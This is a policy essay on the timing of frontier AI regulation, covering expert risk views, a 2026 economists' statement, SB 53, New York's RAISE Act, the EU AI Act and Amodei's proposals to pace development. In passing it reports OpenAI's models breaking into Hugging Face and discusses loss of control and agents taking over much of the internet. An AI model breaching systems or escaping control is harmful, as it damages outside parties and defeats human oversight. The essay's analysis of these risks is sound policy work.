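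Hinton thinks AI could become uncontrollable. Copies of a digital model can share what they have learned by exchanging weights, much faster than people can teach one another, and he knows of few cases of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. In December 2024 he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10–20%. Bengio's argument rests more on uncertainty. In an early interview that the Oman Observer reprinted, he agreed that AI systems then were nowhere near posing an existential risk, but added, "But in one, two, five years? There is too much uncertainty." Both men signed an open letter in October 2023 warning of losing control of autonomous AI, according to The Next Web's *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics* (2023).

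Bengio's argument relies on weaker assumptions than LeCun's. Bengio can be wrong about the likely course of AI and still be right that a modest chance of disaster justifies precautions, while LeCun has to be fairly confident that dangerous abilities will arrive slowly enough for engineers to respond. But a government can't decide which precautions to take from uncertainty alone. Uncertainty could justify anything from an incident report to a worldwide halt, and critics reasonably ask how far the precautions should go.

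### The economists' statement of July 2026

On 13 July 2026, economists published an appeal of three short paragraphs that some people took as a call for AI regulation. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organisers. The appeal began with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates, and had nearly 2,000 two days later, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right.

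The signatories say that AI may become far more powerful within ten years and could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study this and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people. The only specific risk they name is large-scale job displacement. They don't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and they propose no law. SiliconANGLE's headline, *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026), therefore overstates what they ask for.

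In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) explains that he refused to sign because he couldn't tell what he would be endorsing. He feared that the organisers would later publish specific policies and that people would assume he supported them. He also thinks nobody can steer a technology towards creating jobs, because inventors don't know how businesses will use their inventions. James Watt, for example, could not have predicted most uses of steam power. Smith also points out that employment among young Americans was about the same as before ChatGPT.

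But Smith made an exception, calling AI "a very severe security threat" and writing that "we must act on that". Counting him as an opponent of frontier safety rules would misread his position.

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected more broadly on a Cato Institute podcast. Economists are supposed to identify a market failure, show that a regulation would fix it, and consider how the regulation itself might fail. He said the signatories had not identified a market failure. He argued that new machines have always destroyed some jobs and created others, that American unemployment was only 4.1%, and that governments could respond to problems if they appeared. He was especially worried about requiring a regulator's approval before a model is released. He predicted that officials would begin by asking the model who won the 2020 election, and that the approval process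 would turn into censorship.

Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, came closer to signing. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he agreed that AI would become radically more powerful but objected to "upstream governance", meaning rules and institutions designed before anyone knows AI's effects. He rewrote the letter's ending to ask for the ability to respond quickly to problems. One reader replied that this assumes institutions can catch up with something that moves faster than they can legislate.

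Arnold Kling's criticism was the shortest and the weakest. In *Economics Links, 7/19/2026*, Kling (2026) suggested thinking slightly less of every economist who signed, and asked how Daron Acemoglu could sign after arguing that AI doesn't amount to much. Acemoglu had already explained himself. He had helped revise the text, and he has argued for years that companies should design AI to complement workers. That view is consistent with expecting today's AI to add little to productivity.

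Economists also disagreed about jobs. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists about AI's net effect on employment. Eight expected no change, five losses and three gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

The critics' arguments apply only in part to frontier safety laws. Cochrane's demand that regulation address a market failure is hard to meet for unemployment but much easier to meet for cyberattacks, because a careless developer can harm outsiders, as OpenAI did to Hugging Face. His advice to wait and see works better for job losses, which appear in monthly statistics, than for an open-weight release, which nobody can undo. His fear of censorship is a serious objection to a licensing system with vague criteria, but it has little force against a duty to report a break-in.

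### What the speakers stand to gain

Ryan Bourne, who interviewed Cochrane for the Cato podcast, wondered why employees of AI companies had signed. SiliconANGLE counted nearly two dozen signatories from Anthropic and OpenAI, and one of the organisers, Korinek, was on leave at Anthropic. Cochrane suggested that unprofitable companies attract investors by calling AI incredibly powerful, and that regulation protects them from competitors.

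That may explain some of what the companies say, but they have also asked for things that could cost them money. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed in July, asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, wrote that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A slowdown that applied to every company might still suit the leaders, since nobody could overtake them while it lasted.

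People on the other side have interests too. Nvidia earns more when companies race to buy chips. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told a conference in September to "run as fast as you can", while Amodei argued for slowing down. Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in companies that would have to comply with new rules. LeCun now runs AMI Labs, which he founded after leaving Meta. The company promises a new kind of AI, so it benefits if investors believe the current kind is limited. The Trump administration sees AI as a contest with China, and the Treasury secretary told Axios' readers that "the Chinese won't pause".

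Campaign groups raise money more easily when people are frightened. Academics compete for grants and attention, and some consult for companies or start their own. The survey researchers have interests too. O'Donovan and colleagues work at a centre for responsible innovation and conclude that the world needs more dialogue between researchers and the public. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues say it did not influence the analysis.

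Financial interests are a poor guide to who is right. Brynjolfsson and McAfee co-founded Workhelix, which advises organisations on AI, so they share a stake in how seriously people take the technology. Yet one organised the July statement and the other refused to sign it.

A speaker's interests matter most when nobody else can check the evidence. Anyone can examine Smith's employment figures or test LeCun's reasoning about jets, so it matters less who pays them. But when Anthropic says a model is safe enough or too dangerous to release, outsiders often have to rely on tests that the company designed, ran and only partly published.

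## When a rule comes too early and when it comes too late

A rule is premature if the expected outcome of adopting it now is worse than that of waiting to learn more. The expected outcome weights each possible result by its probability, and it includes the harm that happens without the rule as well as any harm the rule does.

Under this definition, whether a decision was well timed depends on what people could know when they made it. A rule against a danger that never appeared may still have been well timed, just as fire insurance can be sensible for a house that never burns.

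### A worked example

Suppose a rule costs society 1 a year, in whatever unit one likes. The danger it addresses may not exist, but if it does, it causes an expected loss of 20 a year, and the rule would halve that loss. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the rule saves 10*p* a year on average. It is worth having when

10p > 1

which means when the danger is more than 10% likely. Someone who thinks the danger is probably imaginary could still support this rule.

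Now suppose that a mistaken rule also does lasting damage. If the danger isn't real, the rule drives away researchers or leaves behind a bad technical standard, at a cost of 3 that remains even if the government repeals the rule after a year. The rule then pays only when

10p > 1 + 3(1 − p)

which works out at *p* > 4/13, or about 31%. The danger is as large as before and the rule costs the same to run, but the government needs to be three times as confident.

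Waiting can also do lasting damage. Suppose that, if the danger is real, a year without the rule lets a developer publish the weights of a dangerous model, which does a lasting harm of 10. Adopting the rule now then prevents an expected harm of 20*p*, and the probability of danger needed to justify adopting it now falls to 4/23, or about 17%.

Someone who thinks the danger is 20% likely should adopt the rule if it is easy to undo, but wait if it would do lasting damage, unless waiting would do lasting damage too. Reversibility matters as much as probability. It is also easier to change, because lawmakers can often make a rule easier to undo but can rarely get experts to agree on the probability.

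The example assumes that people will learn something by waiting. If nobody learns anything in the next year, the government will face the same choice again, having borne the risk for a year for nothing.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British academic David Collingridge described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, a technology is easy to steer, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was an Edwardian royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

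The evidence dilemma is much the same problem applied to AI. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct and actively looking for signs of error. That advice doesn't favour either side in the argument about AI, because it counts against creating a licensing system that would be hard to dismantle and also against releasing something that nobody can recall.

### What early rules cost

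Some early rules have locked in mistakes, including the encryption controls that left weak "export-grade" code on the web for fifteen years. Others proved unworkable before they took effect. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI systems in 2024 and postponed it the next year. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses by up to 16 months, largely because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. Both sets of rules mostly covered how AI is used, so regulating uses doesn't protect against acting too soon. According to an essay in Lawfare, many American bills treat AI as "a static, uniform technology", with definitions that may not fit the next generation of models.

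The best measurements of compliance costs come from privacy law. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate of new releases. That should worry anyone writing a rule for all AI companies. But the GDPR applies to almost every business that handles personal data, whereas SB 53 covers perhaps five to eight developers, so the figures are a poor guide to the effects of a frontier law.

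Large firms can also turn rules to their advantage. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines from 1938 to 1978, let no new company join the major carriers. Investors fear the same for AI, and that fear is reasonable for licensing. It fits SB 1047 less well, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill.

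Opponents of SB 53 instead persuaded legislators to weaken it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators met opponents' concerns by dropping the independent audits planned from 2030 and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Companies can therefore gain from a weak law as well as from one that keeps competitors out, though people who worry about capture usually mention only the latter.

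There is little direct evidence that frontier laws have kept any open models from the public. Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold its next models for images and text from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable, but it objected mainly to privacy law. Liability rules remain a more serious risk to the release of open models than disclosure duties.

Foreign competition limits how long any one country can pause AI development without falling behind. The best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, trail the best closed ones by only about half a year in cyber capabilities, so a year's pause by American companies alone could erase that lead. Writing a report takes staff time but doesn't require a pause, because developers can do it while they train the next model.

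### What late rules cost

Waiting does the most damage when nobody can undo the harm, as with an epidemic or the release of a dangerous open-weight model. A government can at least correct a bad reporting rule the next year.

Legislatures are also slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT, and the first draft had no rules for general-purpose models. The Commission could not enforce such rules until August 2026. California took 23 months to go from introducing SB 1047 to having a law in force, SB 53. In about half that time, models went from failing all of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks to completing most of them.

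In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He points out that models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the code at leading companies. If lawmakers need two to five years to make a rule and don't start until the danger is clear, the rule will arrive two to five years after that.

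The alternative to a slow rule may be a hasty one. In July 2026, soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. That power would probably not have helped, because Hugging Face had stopped the attack before any official could have known which model to shut down. The June order against Anthropic, which set no public standard, is another example of a government acting without a prepared procedure.

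A disaster can lead to a good law if somebody has worked on the law beforehand. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. It could act quickly because it had been debating a stronger drug law since 1933. So even people who think it is too early to pass strict AI rules have a reason to draft them.

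### Rules that produce evidence

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics to advise him, including Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out the group's conclusions in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They take no position on any particular law, but they reject the idea that policymakers must wait for observed harm. In their view, good evidence also includes simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies. Experts who commented on the draft included Yoshua Bengio, who supported SB 1047, and Ion Stoica, who campaigned against it.

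The historical cases mostly concern what happens when governments leave early choices and early information to industry. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the history of the internet that early design decisions are hard to reverse. Companies lock in designs whether or not anyone regulates them, so the point critics of regulation make about laws being hard to reverse applies equally to the technology.

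The California Report on Frontier AI Policy concludes from the history of consumer products and energy that governments should use companies' expertise but have someone independent check the companies' claims. Exxon is an example of why such checks are needed. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues found in 2023 that 63–83% of the global warming projections made by the company's own scientists between 1977 and 2003 had proved accurate. Yet Exxon publicly stressed how uncertain the science was, and the public didn't have the company's better evidence.

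The report recommends what it calls evidence-generating policy. Developers would publish information about their safety practices and tests, outside evaluators and whistleblowers would get legal protection, and a reporting system would collect reports of harmful incidents. The worked example shows why such a rule can be timely when a stricter one isn't. At a 20% probability of danger, the stricter rule, which might do lasting damage, loses 1.4 on average in its first year. A reporting duty might lose only 0.1 and prevent no harm by itself. But if it revealed that the danger was real, the government could adopt the stricter rule, which saves a net 9 a year once the danger is certain. With even a one in ten chance of revealing a real danger, the duty's expected gain is 0.1 × 0.2 × 9, or 0.18, for each year of earlier action.

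The calculation fails if nobody learns anything from the reports. Companies might publish long documents that leave out the awkward parts, and Amodei admits that this is a real risk. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, seized on his remark that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The California group wanted lawmakers to "trust but verify", but once SB 53 had lost its audits, it relied much more on trust than on verification.

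### Triggers and expiry dates

Another way to handle uncertainty is to agree now on what will happen if a test gives a worrying result. Anthropic's safety policy works like this, and so did the blueprint that Li, Stoica and their fellow academics proposed in 2024. A sceptic who expects the test to find nothing gives up little by accepting such a commitment, and someone more worried gets a rule that takes effect without another two years of debate.

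Writing the trigger for such a law is hard. Anthropic's uplift trial in 2025 gave a result just under the company's limit, but it had so few participants that the true uplift could easily have been on either side. A law triggered at that limit would have required nothing, while a law that applied whenever a developer could not rule out the danger would have required the stricter safeguards. Many tests will be inconclusive, so lawmakers have to specify what happens when one is. They also have to specify who runs the test, since a developer that loses money on a positive result may not look very hard for one.

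Companies can also loosen their own promises. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. SB 53 partly deals with this by requiring large developers to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, publish them and comply with them. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives the public a chance to object but doesn't prevent a company from weakening its safeguards.

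An expiry date makes a mistaken rule less likely to last. If it halved the lasting damage in the worked example from 3 to 1.5, the bar for adopting the rule would fall from 31% to about 22%. But lawmakers often renew temporary laws. The 2001 Patriot Act set an expiry date for several surveillance powers, and Congress made most of them permanent in 2006. A law might also lapse just as the danger arrives, so a compulsory review with a vote may be safer than automatic expiry.

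Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a House draft of June 2026 would have stopped states from applying their own laws for three years. Unusually, the expiry date applied to the ban on state rules, which is a sensible precaution in case the federal rules turn out badly.

### What the laws in force require

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports for frontier models. New York's is the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, as SB 1047 would have, but Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53. The European rules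 are older and stricter than these state laws.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Publish and follow a safety framework | Test the model, reduce the risks, secure the weights and notify the Commission |
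| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to withdraw a model | No | No | Yes |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It protects employees who work on these risks if they report serious dangers, and it bans developers from making materially false statements about these risks, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

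Nobody has published a reliable figure for what compliance has cost. For SB 53 the cost is probably small by the industry's standards, because a developer can meet the duty to report on a new model with documents that leading companies already publish. The fines are small too. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1 million on computing and infrastructure every thirteen minutes. A company that size would obey the Californian law to protect its reputation or avoid stricter rules rather than to avoid the fine. A European fine of 3% of turnover is a much bigger threat.

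The public also knows little about what regulators have learned from the laws. California's Office of Emergency Services collects the incident reports, and its first summary is due on 1 January 2027, with the companies' names removed. It may contain very little, because near misses like the Hugging Face breach may not count. Aviation does this better, because NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and controllers since 1976, and regulators learn from them without waiting for a crash. If SB 53 is judged by how much evidence it produces, narrowing its incident categories was probably a worse concession than reducing the fine.

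### The federal position in December 2026

Congress has passed no frontier AI law, though members have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Much of the argument has been about preemption, which means overriding state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposal that would have blocked state AI rules without replacing them with federal ones. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

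Bills that offer federal rules in exchange have since become more common. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were among the original backers of the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, and a developer's duties would depend on its size. The bill would restore the audits that California gave up.

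A draft Senate bill goes further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require companies to design advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Cruz's involvement is a striking change, because he led the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI.

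The right to go to court would be a clear improvement on the June order against Anthropic. But a court can only review a decision properly if the law defines "unsafe". Because the tests are so uncertain, writing that definition will be harder than agreeing on the power.

The White House has stuck to voluntary measures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six AI companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord asks for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to make the accord binding. Even a voluntary accord is far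 from the view that companies need no oversight.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. The Lawfare article *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts tougher oversight and possibly a national standard, but it also predicts that states will keep their different laws for now. These differences raise legal bills, but they let people compare 72-hour reporting with 15-day reporting before committing to one rule. A single federal law passed early would end that comparison.

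### Amodei's two essays on pacing the frontier

In June 2024 Dario Amodei thought SB 1047 came too early, but by September 2026 he was calling for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is that AI had, he says, been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents with similar faults but more ability could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

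He proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

Amodei still thinks the proposed pause of 2023 "made little sense", because nobody could have used the extra time. He argues that the models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone effectively, so studying them to make later models safe was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. This is strictly an argument that the pause would have been premature, since it depends on what people would have learned. It is fairly convincing for research on controlling AI, but it leaves out what governments could have done with the time,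 such as training inspectors and passing a reporting law, which turned out to take years.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, moves from voluntary steps to legislation. He wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and that limit the speed of development. Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The government could use a defined procedure to block dangerous models, including ones a company uses only internally. A company would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait and has delayed its next big training run by six weeks.

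Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for careless harm even if they obey the new rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier in order to set a good example. He thinks the strategy speeds up the race and that the example is "still woefully inadequate".

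The political communication scholar Dave Karpf distrusts Amodei as the source of a warning about commercial pressure. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes the warning but points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. He also rejects Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because banks listen to supervisors backed by government penalties.

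Karpf is right about penalties, and Amodei partly addresses this criticism in his second essay, which came after it, by calling for legal powers. Evaluators without such powers can still be useful because they can notice what a company leaves out of its reports, and the disclosure laws have a gap there.

Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the plan is much too weak. His group's model suggests that a 60–90 day wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Delaying one training run by six weeks would delay it by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. The model's assumptions are very uncertain, but the reasoning is sound, since delaying one step achieves little if the rest of the work isn't waiting for it.

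Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as competition allowed. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would hold back models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, while Lifland would cap the computing power used for AI research. A cap is easier to verify but would also stop harmless research. A capability threshold depends on the same uncertain tests as any other trigger.

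These proposals need different amounts of evidence, for the reason the worked example gives. If a 60-day wait proved pointless, a government could end it and would lose a couple of months. If it paused all AI research and was wrong, it would delay medical advances and might give up a lead it could not regain, so it would need much stronger evidence. Lifland could reply that losing control of superintelligent AI would be the least reversible outcome of all. That is true, and it reduces the evidence needed to justify a pause, but a pause that China didn't join might not make that outcome less likely.

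Companies can't easily agree among themselves on the pace of AI development. In September, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged illegal agreement to slow development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Two months later, campaigners sued to make AI companies freeze their models, as Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026) reported. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support. A statutory waiting period would bind every American developer without requiring a deal between competitors.
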